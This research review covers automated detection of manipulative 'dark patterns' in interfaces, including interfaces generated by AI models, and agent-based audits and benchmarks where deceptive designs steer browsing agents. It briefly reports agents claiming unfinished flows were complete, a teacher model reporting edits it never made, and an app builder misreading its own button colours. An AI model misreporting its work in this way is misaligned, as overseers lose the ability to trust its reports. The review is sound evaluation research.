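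Different definitions explain part of the remaining gap. UIGuard scored only 0.15 on disguised ads, but Shi and colleagues had expanded this category to include banners at the top and bottom of the screen, which UIGuard's definition left out. On small close buttons, UIGuard scored 0.94 and DPGuard 0.49, so the older UIGuard would be the better choice for someone who mainly wanted to catch pop-ups that are hard to close.

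A fair ranking of the detectors would need a shared set of screens, a single list of patterns, and labels from people who built none of the detectors. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) introduces a newer set of 418 web pages that five specialists labelled, but it covers only patterns that affect privacy. A new comparison should also include current models, since the language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

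### What one screen can and can't reveal

Wording is the easiest thing to judge from a screenshot. A confirmshaming button such as "No thanks, I don't care about saving money" is manipulative whatever happens on the next page, which helps explain AutoBot's F1 of 0.97 for this pattern. The test had only 42 examples, but a language model should also handle new phrasings well.

A screenshot also shows which options are selected and which buttons stand out, but these facts aren't enough to tell whether the design is manipulative. AutoBot found 17 of the 18 preselected options in its test, but also raised roughly ten false alarms. The default in the cancellation dialog fairly clearly serves the company, because the user came to cancel and the selected option continues the membership.

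Better vision cannot establish whether a claim on a screen is true. One of the experts in Kocyigit and colleagues' study said of a countdown timer that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful". A detector working only from a picture would be guessing if it called an urgency message fake. It could reasonably report that the message is present, and a separate test could check whether the deadline is real.

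AutoBot has the same difficulty with missing elements as the 2019 crawl, because it judges only what appears in its table. The language model can attach the problem to another element, for example by flagging an "Accept" button because there is no way to refuse, but only if it notices what is missing. DPGuard also has to notice missing elements to detect forced enrollment, and its F1 for that category was only 0.44 for apps and 0.34 for websites. Generated components should be somewhat easier to judge, since the whole component often fits in one picture, with nothing hidden further down the page.

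Models that see only a single screen mostly cannot detect patterns that develop over time. Mansur and colleagues excluded items sneaked into a basket, and Nayak and colleagues excluded repeated interruptions and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024), a later paper on mobile apps, describes such restrictions as a general limitation of earlier detectors. UIGuard and AidUI report scores for nagging, which UIGuard's taxonomy defines as a pop-up that appears "unexpectedly and repeatedly", but they can recognise only the pop-up from one screenshot, not whether it repeats.

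Giving a model a screenshot of every step helps only partly. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested language models on screenshots and text from tasks that contained manipulative designs. The models identified at least one pattern in 63% or more of the tasks, but they were right on only 32% to 71% of the individual steps, depending on the model. They had particular trouble when a pattern was not visually obvious or took several actions to get around. A person or program also has to reach each step before a detector can examine it.

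## Can agents audit tasks that take several steps?

A browsing agent is a language model connected to a browser, so it can click, type and look at the result before choosing its next action. In a test on data brokers' websites, one agent found about three quarters of the manipulative patterns that people had found and raised few false alarms, but it missed most cases of hidden information. Researchers have also used agents as test subjects to see whether a design diverts them from a user's goal. Those results are harder to interpret, because the same designs don't always divert agents and people.

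### Patterns that no single page contains

Some designs are manipulative only because of how their pages work together. In the cancellation dialog discussed earlier, the page that states a cancellation fee would be unobjectionable if the member already knew about the fee. The manipulation is in leaving the fee out of the earlier pages. Similarly, one page asking why a member is leaving does little harm, but five in a row may wear people down, especially if joining took one click. Terms.law's *Dark patterns, subscriptions and AI-designed flows* (2025) describes a well-known case, the multi-step "Iliad" process for cancelling Amazon Prime. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in 2025 over its enrollment and cancellation practices.

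Sun and colleagues found similar problems when they examined how Californians can ask data brokers for their personal information. For example, a section headed "California Privacy Rights" may look complete but omit a way to submit requests that appears elsewhere on the site. To notice the omission, an auditor has to find the other page and remember what the first one said.

Obstruction can also be visible on one screen, as when a form requires a government ID before it accepts a request, but an auditor still has to reach that form.

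### How the agent worked through a site

Sun and colleagues built their agent from GPT-5 and browser-use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser. The agent received screenshots and the page's HTML. On each site it followed the same route as the person who had recorded the process for the human coders:

1. Follow the links at the bottom of the home page that seem relevant to privacy rights, and read those pages.
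2. List every way to request personal data, such as a form, an email address or a phone number.
3. Open the form, choose California and "consumer", and wait for any new fields to appear.
4. Record each field and whether it is compulsory, then stop without submitting the form.
5. Decide whether each of eight patterns is present, and give evidence.

For each pattern the agent had to supply the page's address, the exact text, the action that revealed the problem, what happened next and a short reason. For the late fee in the cancellation dialog, a record in this format might look like this:

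| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Page | Final cancellation page |
| Exact text | "A $25 cancellation fee will appear on your last bill" |
| Action | Confirmed the cancellation on the previous page |
| Outcome | The fee appeared for the first time |
| Reason | No earlier page in the process mentioned a fee |

Even when the agent found nothing, it had to quote the part of the site it had checked as evidence. This helps a reviewer tell a clean site from one that the agent barely examined. The software also saved screenshots, the pages' code and a video of each session. The audits cost about $0.52 per site on average, or roughly $240 for all 456 brokers.

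### Why examples helped and a role did not

The researchers tried four prompts on the 100 sites that people had labelled. The first contained the instructions and a definition of each pattern, and each later prompt added to the one before.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and definitions | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| + role of an expert auditor | 49.9% | 73.3% | 59.4% |
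| + examples of each pattern | 79.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| + worked reasoning for each example | 88.0% | 74.4% | 80.7% |

The role prompt described the model as working for a regulator and instructed it to find every potential dark pattern. With this prompt, the model found more dark patterns, but half of the cases it flagged were now false positives. The role probably made the agent more likely to flag a design without making it better at distinguishing dark patterns from other designs.

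The examples supplied that standard. Each described an interface, the reasonable expectation it violated and how it impeded the request. Defining "creating barriers" as making a task unnecessarily complicated doesn't specify how much identity checking is necessary, but an example can show that asking for biometric data goes too far. Adding examples raised precision by 30 percentage points and hardly changed recall, so the main benefit was fewer false alarms. Adding worked reasoning raised F1 by another 3.8 points, which could be chance.

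The last two scores may overstate how well the agent would do on unfamiliar sites, because the researchers based most of the examples on the 100 test sites. They removed details about individual companies and added some cases from other research, but the agent still had descriptions of the kinds of defect on those sites. Writing the examples from 50 sites and testing on the other 50 would have avoided this problem.

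### Results by pattern

Sun and colleagues report percentages for each pattern under the fourth prompt. The counts in this table are the whole numbers that fit those percentages.

| Pattern and an example | Cases people found | Agent found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps: a separate request for each email address or device | 22 | 20 | 1 | 93.0% |
| Visual prominence: a banner that outshines the request link | 21 | 21 | 4 | 91.3% |
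| Creating barriers: a demand for government ID | 49 | 42 | 4 | 88.4% |
| Feedforward ambiguity: a "privacy request" link that leads to account creation | 42 | 32 | 2 | 84.2% |
| Information without context: request instructions under "Contact Us" | 37 | 28 | 2 | 83.6% |
| Conflicting information: one page accepts email, another only a form | 31 | 22 | 1 | 81.5% |
| Privacy mazes: instructions scattered over several pages | 22 | 16 | 10 | 66.7% |
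| Hidden information: a link that looks like ordinary text | 42 | 17 | 3 | 54.8% |

The agent did best when the evidence was on one screen, such as a compulsory field. Its recall for hidden information was only 40.5%, and this pattern accounted for 25 of its 68 misses. Privacy mazes accounted for 10 of its 27 false alarms, perhaps because it is hard to say how many pages a flow must have to count as a maze.

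Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent loses track of earlier pages as its record of the session grows and the software compresses it. They didn't test this, and it can't explain every miss, because some hidden information was on the page the agent had open, behind a "read more" link or in text that didn't look clickable. Opening every collapsed section might help in these cases. For patterns spread over several pages, the researchers suggest that the agent keep a list of key facts, such as each submission method and where it appeared, and judge the site only at the end.

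The low recall also distorts estimates of how common hidden information is. The agent reported it on 21% of the sites it completed among the 356 unlabelled brokers. If its error rates were the same there as in the test, the true figure would be about 44%. The paper also lists a "ground truth" prevalence of 21% for the labelled sites, but this appears to be the agent's count. People found hidden information on about 45% of them.

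The agent's explanations were accurate in 98.5% of the cases where it correctly identified a pattern. That figure excludes false alarms, so it doesn't show how easily a reviewer could spot a mistaken report from its explanation.

### Flows that the agent did not finish

An agent may stop halfway through a form and report that it has finished. The browser software recorded success on 95% of the 100 labelled sites and 89% of the others. When Sun and colleagues required the agent to report anything that had blocked it, and counted those runs as failures, the completion rate fell to 87% on the labelled sites and 79% on the others. These figures still depend partly on the agent's own reports, so a run that it wrongly considered complete could count as a success.

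The accuracy figures cover only completed flows. If the agent completes 79% of flows and finds 74% of the patterns in those, it finds about 59% of all patterns, assuming patterns are equally common in the flows it didn't complete. They may be more common there. In about 10% of the failures, the agent couldn't locate the request process, possibly because the site had hidden it. The researchers counted these as failed runs because they couldn't tell whether the cause was a manipulative design or a shortcoming of the agent.

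About half of the failures came from browser crashes, timeouts and sites' security checks. The researchers didn't try to get past the security checks, so the audit didn't cover those sites. They also ran the agent on each site only once, so it is unclear how many failures a second attempt would have fixed or how often the agent would have changed its verdict.

Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents for triage and having people decide the borderline cases. Their review would remove many false alarms but wouldn't recover the patterns the agents missed.

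### Watching whether a design steers an agent

An agent can also take the place of a user. The auditor gives it a goal, such as buying a bouquet, and checks whether it ends up with anything that wasn't part of the goal. This comes closer to measuring a design's effect than a checklist does, and the result doesn't depend on whether the agent recognises a manipulative pattern.

*DECEPTICON* contains 700 tasks of this kind, 600 on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. Each has one manipulative pattern that a user can avoid while still completing the task. The researchers produced 1,990 candidates with language models and discarded almost 70% after human review. They also made a clean version of each generated task, without the pattern. On the clean versions, six agents succeeded at least 98.7% of the time and never reached the outcome the pattern was meant to produce. When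 they reached that outcome on the manipulative versions, the pattern was therefore very likely the cause.

The patterns steered the six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts on the generated sites, averaging 71%. On the archived sites the average was 66%, slightly below the "over 70%" in the paper's abstract. Two hundred people attempted the same tasks without knowing about the patterns, which steered them 31% of the time on generated sites and 33% on archived ones.

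The detection scores given earlier came from four of these models and ranged from 32% of individual steps for GPT-4o to 71% for GPT-5. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the clean pages, so the scores don't show how useful these detectors would be in an audit.

An agent can recognise a pattern and still fail to avoid it. When the researchers told GPT-5 which kind of pattern was on the site and how to avoid it, the pattern still steered it in 39% of attempts, down from 71%. In one case, an agent without such a warning worked out that a consent question was a deceptive double negative, then chose the answer that shared the user's data. An auditor should therefore ask the agent to judge the interface, as well as recording the outcome of its attempt.

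### When an agent avoids a pattern by failing

An agent may have a low steering rate only because it is bad at using websites. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested six agents on four websites they had built. A single pattern steered the agents 41% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. In about two thirds of its runs, Agent-E neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern. Recordings showed that weaker agents sometimes got stuck at a pop-up or gave up before reaching the checkout page that contained the pattern.

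This may also explain part of a surprising result in *DECEPTICON*, where larger versions of the same model were easier to steer. The steering rate rose from 44% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL to 74% for the largest. Task success also rose, from 12% to 39%, so the smallest version may have met fewer of the patterns. Longer reasoning also seems to have done some harm. One agent dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of quality and bought that air fryer.

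The meaning of an abandoned task depends on what the agent was trying to do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of six agents and 16 types of pattern, counts abandoning a task as successfully avoiding a pattern. That makes sense when the task is a purchase and the pattern adds an unwanted item. It is wrong for a cancellation, because a company that obstructs cancellation wants members to give up. An auditor of a cancellation flow should treat an abandoned attempt as possible evidence of obstruction and check whether the agent would have succeeded without the obstacle.

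### Can an agent stand in for a person?

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on 313 tasks across 55 live websites, mostly for shopping, food and travel. A browser extension inserted a manipulative pattern into the page while the person or agent was using it. Of the 29 participants, 25 believed the patterns came from the websites.

On average, the patterns steered people and agents about equally often, succeeding 32.5% of the time against people and between 31.7% and 37.6% of the time against the five agents. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents could serve as a useful proxy for the group they recruited, young, well-educated people who often shop online. The results for individual patterns make this less convincing. The table shows how often each pattern succeeded against people and three of the agents. The first two agents receive screenshots and HTML,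 while Anthropic's agent receives only screenshots.

| Pattern | People | GPT-5, browser-use | Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser-use | Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Preselection | 56% | 63% | 87% | 81% |
| Trick wording | 53% | 57% | 49% | 66% |
| Disguised ad | 40% | 31% | 55% | 16% |
| Confirmshaming | 15% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| Pop-up ad | 14% | 0% | 3% | 34% |
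| Fake social proof | 9% | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| Forced action | 8% | 9% | 9% | 17% |
| False hierarchy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents and people both fell most often for hidden information, preselection and trick wording, so an agent could help an auditor decide which kinds of pattern to examine first. It would be a poor guide to how many people a particular design misleads. For example, preselection steered people in 19 of 34 cases and Gemini in 26 of 30. No difference between people and agents on a single pattern was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with around 30 cases for each pattern in each group, the study could easily have missed large differences.

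Some of the gaps come from how an agent receives the page. Browser-use draws boxes around the controls it finds in the HTML, so its agents could see a faint close button that people and screenshot-only agents overlooked. The boxes sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" next to a disguised button, which may explain why two of the three browser-use agents clicked more of those ads. An auditor who changed only this software could get a different verdict on the same page.

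People and agents may also behave alike for different reasons. Several participants said they closed pop-ups by reflex, without reading them, and one was used to the "moral pressure" of buttons worded to make users feel guilty. Guo and colleagues caution that agents lack the emotions, fatigue and changing attention that affect people. They also note that previous research found older and less educated consumers more susceptible. Nobody has shown that an agent told to act like such a person becomes more susceptible too.

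*SusBench* and *DECEPTICON* report that manipulative designs steered people at similar rates, 32.5% and 31%, but their results for agents differ widely. Social proof, for example, steered agents 60% to 94% of the time in *DECEPTICON* and under 10% of the time in *SusBench*. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. In the *SusBench* example, a message about other customers promotes a free trial unrelated to the task, and the agent can click "No, thanks". At least some *DECEPTICON* tasks ask for the "best" product, so an agent may treat a promotional message as relevant information. Steering rates also depend on the scoring. *SusBench* counts hidden information as successful if the person or agent doesn't click the link that reveals an extra fee, even if the fee wouldn't have changed the decision.

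Agents could also stop resembling people as developers make them harder to fool. *Don't Click That* presents a second model that checks each click an agent proposes and blocks those it classifies as deceptive. During training, approving a deceptive click carried up to ten times the penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. The second model reduced the share of tasks in which one agent fell for a deceptive element from 23.5% to 1.5%. The pages were still just as misleading for people, but nearly all of them would seem harmless to an auditor who used the protected agent as a stand-in for users.

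Testing whether a page steers an agent is therefore better for finding problems than for showing that the page is safe. If an agent repeatedly ends up with an unwanted subscription on one version of a page but not on an otherwise identical version, the auditor has found a design that deserves human review. If the agent avoids the subscription, people may still be tricked into it.

### Auditing an app that the auditor controls

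A generated app is easier to audit than somebody else's website, because the auditor can run the server, create test accounts and return the app to an earlier state. An audit of the cancellation flow could work like this:

1. Save a copy of the database that includes one paying member.
2. Have an agent join with a new account, and count the screens and decisions.
3. Restore the saved copy, have an agent cancel the existing membership, and count again.
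4. Check in the database whether the membership has ended and whether the app has recorded a fee.
5. Restore the copy, remove the preselection from "Pause my membership instead", and repeat the cancellation.

If 14 of 20 runs ended with a paused membership in the original version and only 1 of 20 in the changed version, the preselection would clearly affect this agent, regardless of how a detector classified the screenshot. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for misleading charts, changing only the chart and keeping the task, available actions and scoring fixed. Ersoy and colleagues' websites show how to automate the comparison. A setting in the web address switches each pattern on or off, every control has a permanent label, and simple rules check the log of clicks. For a warranty sneaked into the basket, the rules test whether the site added it and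 whether the agent left it there and then checked out.

The auditor could also complete steps that Sun and colleagues avoided on real sites, such as submitting the final request, and find obstacles that appear afterwards. Moving the server's clock forward by a month would show whether a free trial turns into a paid subscription without a reminder. Because the auditor has the code, a program could list the app's pages and form fields and identify those the agent never reached. That would be a better check on completion than the agent's own report.

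Controlling the app would solve only some of the problems with agents. Removing every security check and browser crash from Sun and colleagues' audit would have raised completion from 81% to at most about 91%. Many failures occurred because the agent couldn't find a form or didn't open all its parts. Someone would still have to decide whether an identity check was excessive. A generated app may also be unfinished. If a "Cancel membership" button leaves the database unchanged, the audit has found a serious defect, but the model may never have written the code behind the button.

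## Do published detector scores hold for newly generated interfaces?

Published detector scores come from tests on sites designed by people or on pages where researchers deliberately inserted a manipulative pattern. Nobody appears to have tested these detectors on human-labelled interfaces that a model made manipulative without being asked to. The scores may not hold for generated interfaces, because generated designs differ from those in the tests, manipulative designs may be more or less common among them, and some of the test labels are wrong.

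### Different designs

A detector's overall score depends on the mix of patterns in its test set. Suppose a detector finds 95% of manipulative wording but only 50% of buttons that steer people by colour or size. It would find 86% of the patterns in a test set that is 80% wording and 20% buttons, but only 59% if those proportions were reversed. Generated shop components may be closer to the mix with more buttons, since interface interference was the most common strategy in *Deception at Scale*.

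Generated interfaces can also contain faults that a professional designer would probably catch. *When Designers Meet GenAI*, by Ye, Hu and colleagues, audited the app builders Figma Make, Lovable and v0 on privacy-related screens such as cookie banners and account deletion. In one consent screen, "Accept and Continue" stood out, but Figma Make gave the "Decline" button white text and a transparent background on a white page, which made it invisible. A program searching the code would find the decline button, but a model analysing the screenshot would find no way to refuse. Finished commercial sites probably contain few such faults, so a detector's score on those sites is little guide to how it would handle them in generated interfaces.

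### How prevalence changes the share of correct alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative components and clears 90% of clean ones. The table shows the results when it checks 1,000 components.

| | Half are manipulative | One in twenty is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative components | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| Clean components | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
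| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 32% |
| Share of unflagged components that are clean | 90% | 99% |

In general, if r is the detector's recall, f is the share of clean components that it wrongly flags, and p is the prevalence, then:

precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Test sets often contain about as many manipulative screens as clean ones. Shi and colleagues, for example, collected 3,348 manipulative screens and 3,377 clean ones. An even split is realistic for some generated interfaces. Just over half of the components in *Deception at Scale* contained a manipulative pattern, and Ye and colleagues found one in 63% to 66% of screens from each app builder. But it is unrealistic for others, such as search panels. Only 4 of the 72 search panels in *Deception at Scale* contained a pattern, and at that rate about 65% of the detector's alarms would be false.

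Each pattern is also rarer than all patterns combined. *Deception at Scale* reports 114 instances of hidden or missing information in 1,080 components, so at most 11% of the components contained it. If a detector for that pattern alone had the same 90% rates, about half of its alarms would be false.

Prevalence can change with a single sentence in the prompt. One designer asked Figma Make for a data-request page and added "make it feel secure and respectful". None of the five pages generated from this prompt contained a pattern, but all five did after Ye and colleagues removed that sentence. They tried about 200 such deletions, so a few large differences could be due to chance. Still, if prevalence varies this much between prompts, no single precision figure can describe a detector. Researchers could instead report recall and the false-alarm rate, so that auditors could calculate precision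 for their own case. This calculation would still assume that both rates stay the same on new designs.

### Faulty labels

Existing datasets have faults that make detectors hard to evaluate. In the doctoral thesis *Mitigating Deceptive Design*, Koçyiğit (2026) reviewed them and found noisy labels and samples that didn't represent the variety of manipulative designs. To illustrate the labelling problem, Koçyiğit contrasts a manipulative countdown timer with a false positive. One dataset also contained empty and duplicate entries. Duplicates can inflate a score if copies appear in both the training and test data, because a model can then do well by memorising them. The thesis also presents a new benchmark, which experts on manipulative design labelled using a recent unified classification.

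Even a few wrong labels can badly distort a detector's score when manipulative patterns are rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 components are manipulative, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 5 manipulative components are labeled "clean", and 95 clean ones are labeled "manipulative". A perfect detector flags the 100 manipulative components, and 95 of those match the labels, so its measured precision is 95%. But 190 components are labeled manipulative, so its measured recall is only 50%. If half the components were manipulative, the same error rate would put both figures at 95%.

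Relabelling can't fix an unrepresentative sample. *Don't Click That* collected 200 manipulative screens from real sites, but chose sites known for aggressive marketing. A detector could do well on those screens and still miss milder designs.

Coders can also agree on labels that other people reject. Ye and colleagues asked 17 professional designers to create pages with Figma Make, then explained what manipulative patterns are. Thirteen designers saw none in their own pages. When the researchers pointed some out, five of the 13 agreed, six disagreed, and two accepted only some of the examples. Several argued that giving "Accept" and "Decline" different colours makes the choice clearer. The designers had some interest in defending their work, and one had deliberately hidden "Reject all" to collect more data. But the objection about colour is reasonable, and a detector that accepted such colour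 differences would score lower against the researchers' labels.

### Tests on other kinds of interface

Two studies published in May 2026 moved away from the usual test sets. In *UX experts vs. AI*, Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to generate 200 interface images, in matched manipulative and harmless versions, and had people judge them. They also had language models judge 200 screenshots of human-made designs from the AidUI dataset.

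This set-up doesn't test whether models can detect manipulative patterns in generated interfaces, because the models judged only human-made ones. It also can't show whether a difference in scores comes from the judges' skill or the difficulty of the images. If people scored 80% on the generated images and models scored 70% on the human-made ones, the generated images might have been easier. Both groups would have to judge both sets to rule that out. GPT-4.1 presumably made the manipulative versions on request, so they may differ from the designs it produces unprompted.

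Król (2026), in *Automated Detection of Deceptive Design Patterns on University Websites*, applied browser extensions and a GPT-based analysis to the sites of all 65 public universities in Poland, and concludes that current tools offer "merely fragmented detection" of selected patterns. University sites have few shopping carts or limited-time offers, so they are probably a hard test for tools developed on shopping sites. The study suggests that a detector may do worse on a new kind of site, but it doesn't show how the same tools would do on generated pages. When two tools disagree, someone has to check the pages to find out which is wrong.

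### Planting known patterns

Researchers can avoid some disputes over labels by planting a known pattern in a clean page. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small detector this way. It looks for 19 interface problems, of which five are manipulative patterns and the rest concern accessibility, usability and layout.

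They prepared the pages in five steps:

1. A language model rebuilt real web pages as new pages in a variety of styles.
2. A much larger "teacher" model, Qwen3-VL-235B, checked which of the 19 problems each page already had.
3. The teacher edited the page to add another problem, such as a guilt-inducing decline link.
4. Software rendered the result, and the teacher compared both versions to confirm that the problem was present and noticeable. If not, it tried again up to three times.
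5. Some pages went through this process again, until they had two or three planted problems.

The check in step 4 was necessary because the teacher often reported success after adding only a hidden comment or a change too small to see.

The detector is Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. It receives a page's HTML and one to four screenshots, and answers yes or no for each problem. Mehta and colleagues trained it on 9,251 pages with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. They scored each answer by its F1. For example, if a page has two planted problems, an answer that finds one and adds one false alarm scores 0.5.

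The table shows F1 on 500 other pages:

| Pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmshaming | 53% | 97% |
| Misdirection, such as a bright "Subscribe" beside a faint "No thanks" | 3% | 55% |
| Hidden costs | 77% | 97% |
| Trick questions | 62% | 100% |
| Forced continuity, such as a subscription page with no way to cancel | 29% | 95% |
| All 19 problems | 36% | 84% |

After training, precision rose from 44% to 94%, and recall from 30% to 76%. Part of the improvement came from learning to answer in the required format. Answers without readable labels counted as finding nothing, and training cut their share from a fifth to 4%.

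The detector handles misdirection worst of the five manipulative patterns, which is worrying because visual steering was so common in *Deception at Scale*. Mehta and colleagues think the poor result is partly due to the small screenshots, which measure only 448 by 544 pixels. The high score for hidden costs covers only fees planted on the page in tiny, faint type. In the cancellation dialog described earlier, the fee appears only on the next page, so the detector could not detect it.

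Every test page had at least one planted problem, so the results don't show how the detector performs on clean pages. Training didn't cover clean pages either, and an answer of "no problems" always scored zero. If clean pages produced as many false alarms as the test pages did, and only one page in twenty had a problem, precision would fall from 94% to about 44%.

*Don't Click That* contains 200 screens with deceptive patterns from real sites, 297 generated pages with planted patterns, and 910 ordinary pages. For most of the planted patterns, a language model read a generated page, invented a realistic task for a user, and rewrote the page to work against that task. The researchers made fake pop-ups and other overlays from templates with random variations. People then checked the pages and drew boxes around the correct and deceptive elements.

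The researchers used these boxes to train the model that checks a browsing agent's clicks. The model receives a screenshot, a task and the position of a proposed click, and classifies the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive. The training clicks were at the centre of the correct element, at the centre of the deceptive one, or at random points elsewhere.

The trained model gave the right verdict only about 56% of the time. It wrongly approved deceptive clicks at a rate of 10%, compared with 28% for a version trained without heavier penalties for serious errors. These figures are compatible with the large drop in successful deceptions reported for agents that used the model. A wrong rejection does an agent little harm because the agent can try another click, but in an audit each wrong rejection would be a false alarm.

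### Are planted patterns too obvious?

Planted patterns may be easier to detect than those a model produces unprompted, in which case tests that use them overstate a detector's ability. This is likely for Mehta and colleagues' test, because they wrote their prompts to make each problem unambiguous and the teacher rejected changes it couldn't detect. Any pattern the teacher couldn't recognise would therefore be missing from the test. A slightly brighter "Accept" button is typical of generated interfaces but might well have been rejected.

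A detector could also learn to spot signs of editing instead of manipulation. Because it reads the page's code, it might notice that an inserted link is written in a different style from the rest. Researchers could check for this by having the teacher make harmless edits, such as adding an ordinary link, and counting how often the detector flags them.

Careful work can make planted patterns convincing. Only four of the 29 participants in *SusBench* suspected that Guo and colleagues had inserted the patterns, and one of them had noticed the same kind of pop-up on several sites. But designing and checking a good insertion took the researchers about 30 minutes. At that rate, preparing Mehta and colleagues' roughly 10,000 pages would take at least 5,000 hours. A convincing pattern can also be blatant, because shoppers are used to obvious pop-ups.

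Mehta and colleagues' pages could be used to measure the difference. Before the teacher edited them, some already had problems of the kind a model produces unprompted. The researchers left these out of the scoring because they hadn't planted them. If people labeled a random sample of the unedited pages, researchers could compare the detector's recall on those problems with its recall on planted ones. *Don't Click That* breaks down its main results by type of site, but its real and planted patterns would allow a similar comparison.

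### Does a model judge its own designs leniently?

The easiest way to check a generated page is to ask the model that wrote it. This would be risky if the model missed more manipulative patterns in its own pages than in other models' pages, but no one appears to have tested this directly.

In two studies, models misjudged their own work. The teacher model in Mehta and colleagues' study reported edits it hadn't made. In Ye and colleagues' study, a designer asked Lovable to "use the same color for buttons" in a cookie banner. Lovable produced a vivid blue "Accept" and a white "Decline", then concluded from the code that both were blue. "Decline" was blue only in dark mode, and the page opened in light mode. This looks more like a misreading of complicated code than leniency, and a screenshot would probably have revealed the mistake. Neither example shows that the model would have judged someone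 else's page more accurately.

To test for leniency, researchers could have two models judge each other's pages as well as their own, without telling them who wrote what. In this invented result, the figures are the share of human-labelled patterns that each model found:

| Judge | Pages by model A | Pages by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 78% | 80% |

Model A misses far more patterns in its own pages than in model B's, while model B does about equally well on both. This suggests that A is biased in favour of its own pages. If B had also found only 60% of the patterns in A's pages, the more likely explanation would be that those patterns are harder to detect.

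A model can be lenient in this sense without preferring its own work. If it treats preselected newsletter boxes as normal, it may both produce them and fail to flag them. Another model trained on similar web pages could miss them too, so using a different judge may not be enough.

### Do repeated runs agree?

A detector built on a language model can give different verdicts on the same page, but published tests often don't measure how much the verdicts vary. Sun and colleagues ran their agent once on each data broker's site. Mehta and colleagues trained one detector with one random seed, so it is unclear how much a second training run would have changed the scores.

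If a detector flags a borderline component in 70% of runs, any two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the auditor runs it five times and takes the majority verdict, the component has an 84% chance of being flagged. Voting makes the verdict more consistent, but it makes it more accurate only if the component is manipulative. If the component is harmless, voting raises the chance of a false alarm from 70% to 84%.

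### The missing test

The missing test is to run several detectors on generated interfaces that people have already labelled. It could start with the public set of components that Chen and colleagues labelled for *Deception at Scale*, or with the 2,945 screens that two people on Ye's team labelled independently, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9.

Neither collection is ideal. The coders for *Deception at Scale* relied partly on design rationales, which a detector working from the page alone wouldn't have. Ye and colleagues' collection is much less varied than its size suggests, because its screens came from only 335 prompts, 208 of them shortened versions of the others, and repeated runs of the same prompt gave similar designs. Both collections also use models that are no longer current.

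A new test could work as follows:

1. Collect prompts from people who build sites, and generate working pages with several current models. Include neutral and commercial requests, and keep the JavaScript.
2. Have three people who built none of the detectors code each interface from the working page and its source, without seeing a design rationale or the model's name. Publish each person's labels.
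3. Fix every detector's settings before anyone compares its verdicts with the labels, and run it five times on each interface.
4. Have the coders re-examine a mix of flagged and unflagged interfaces, without telling them which are which, to find patterns they missed.
5. Report recall and the false-alarm rate for each pattern and each kind of component.
6. Plant the same patterns in clean pages from the same models, and report those scores separately.

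If a pattern appears in one interface in twenty, 1,000 interfaces would contain about 50 cases. A detector that found 45 of them would have a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. That interval would be narrow enough to tell a good detector from a poor one, but not to rank two good ones. It would be wider if many of the cases came from the same prompt, so collecting more prompts would be better than generating more interfaces from each.

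## Could an automated audit serve as a check before release?

A release check is an automated test that determines whether an interface can reach users or needs review first. Before releasing a new version of a model, its developer could generate interfaces from a fixed set of prompts and compare how often manipulative patterns appear with the rate for the previous version. An app builder could check every interface before it goes live. Current detectors are probably good enough to compare two models if people check a sample of the verdicts, but they raise too many false alarms to block pages on their own.

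### Comparing a new model with the old one

A developer could test a new model in five steps:

1. Collect several hundred prompts for carts, sign-up forms, cancellation flows and so on, with both neutral and commercial wording, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Generate the same number of interfaces with the old model and the new one.
3. Run one detector, with fixed settings, on both sets.
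4. Compare the share of interfaces it flags, pattern by pattern.
5. Have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged interfaces from each model.

Suppose 30% of the old model's interfaces are manipulative and 40% of the new model's are. A detector that finds 80% of manipulative interfaces and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would flag 31% of the old model's interfaces and 38% of the new model's. The measured gap is 7 points, smaller than the true gap of 10. But with 1,000 interfaces from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the measured gap runs from about 3 points to 11, so the developer can be fairly sure that the new model is worse. About 60 of the new model's 380 flagged interfaces are clean, but this hardly matters because nobody has to act on individual flags.

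As with comparisons between prompts, the result misleads if the detector's error rates differ between the two sets. If the new model is no more manipulative than the old one but its brighter buttons raise the false-alarm rate to 20%, the detector again flags 38%. The labels from step 5 protect against this mistake, because they give the developer separate error rates for each model and a way to correct the result:

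true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.38 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 40% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, and (0.38 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 30% if it is 20%.

Comparing flag rates between models is a poor way to find rare but serious patterns. If hidden fees rose from 1 in 1,000 interfaces with the old model to 5 in 1,000 with the new one, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 11 of every 1,000 interfaces from the old model and 14 from the new one. Someone would have to review the flagged interfaces to notice the change.

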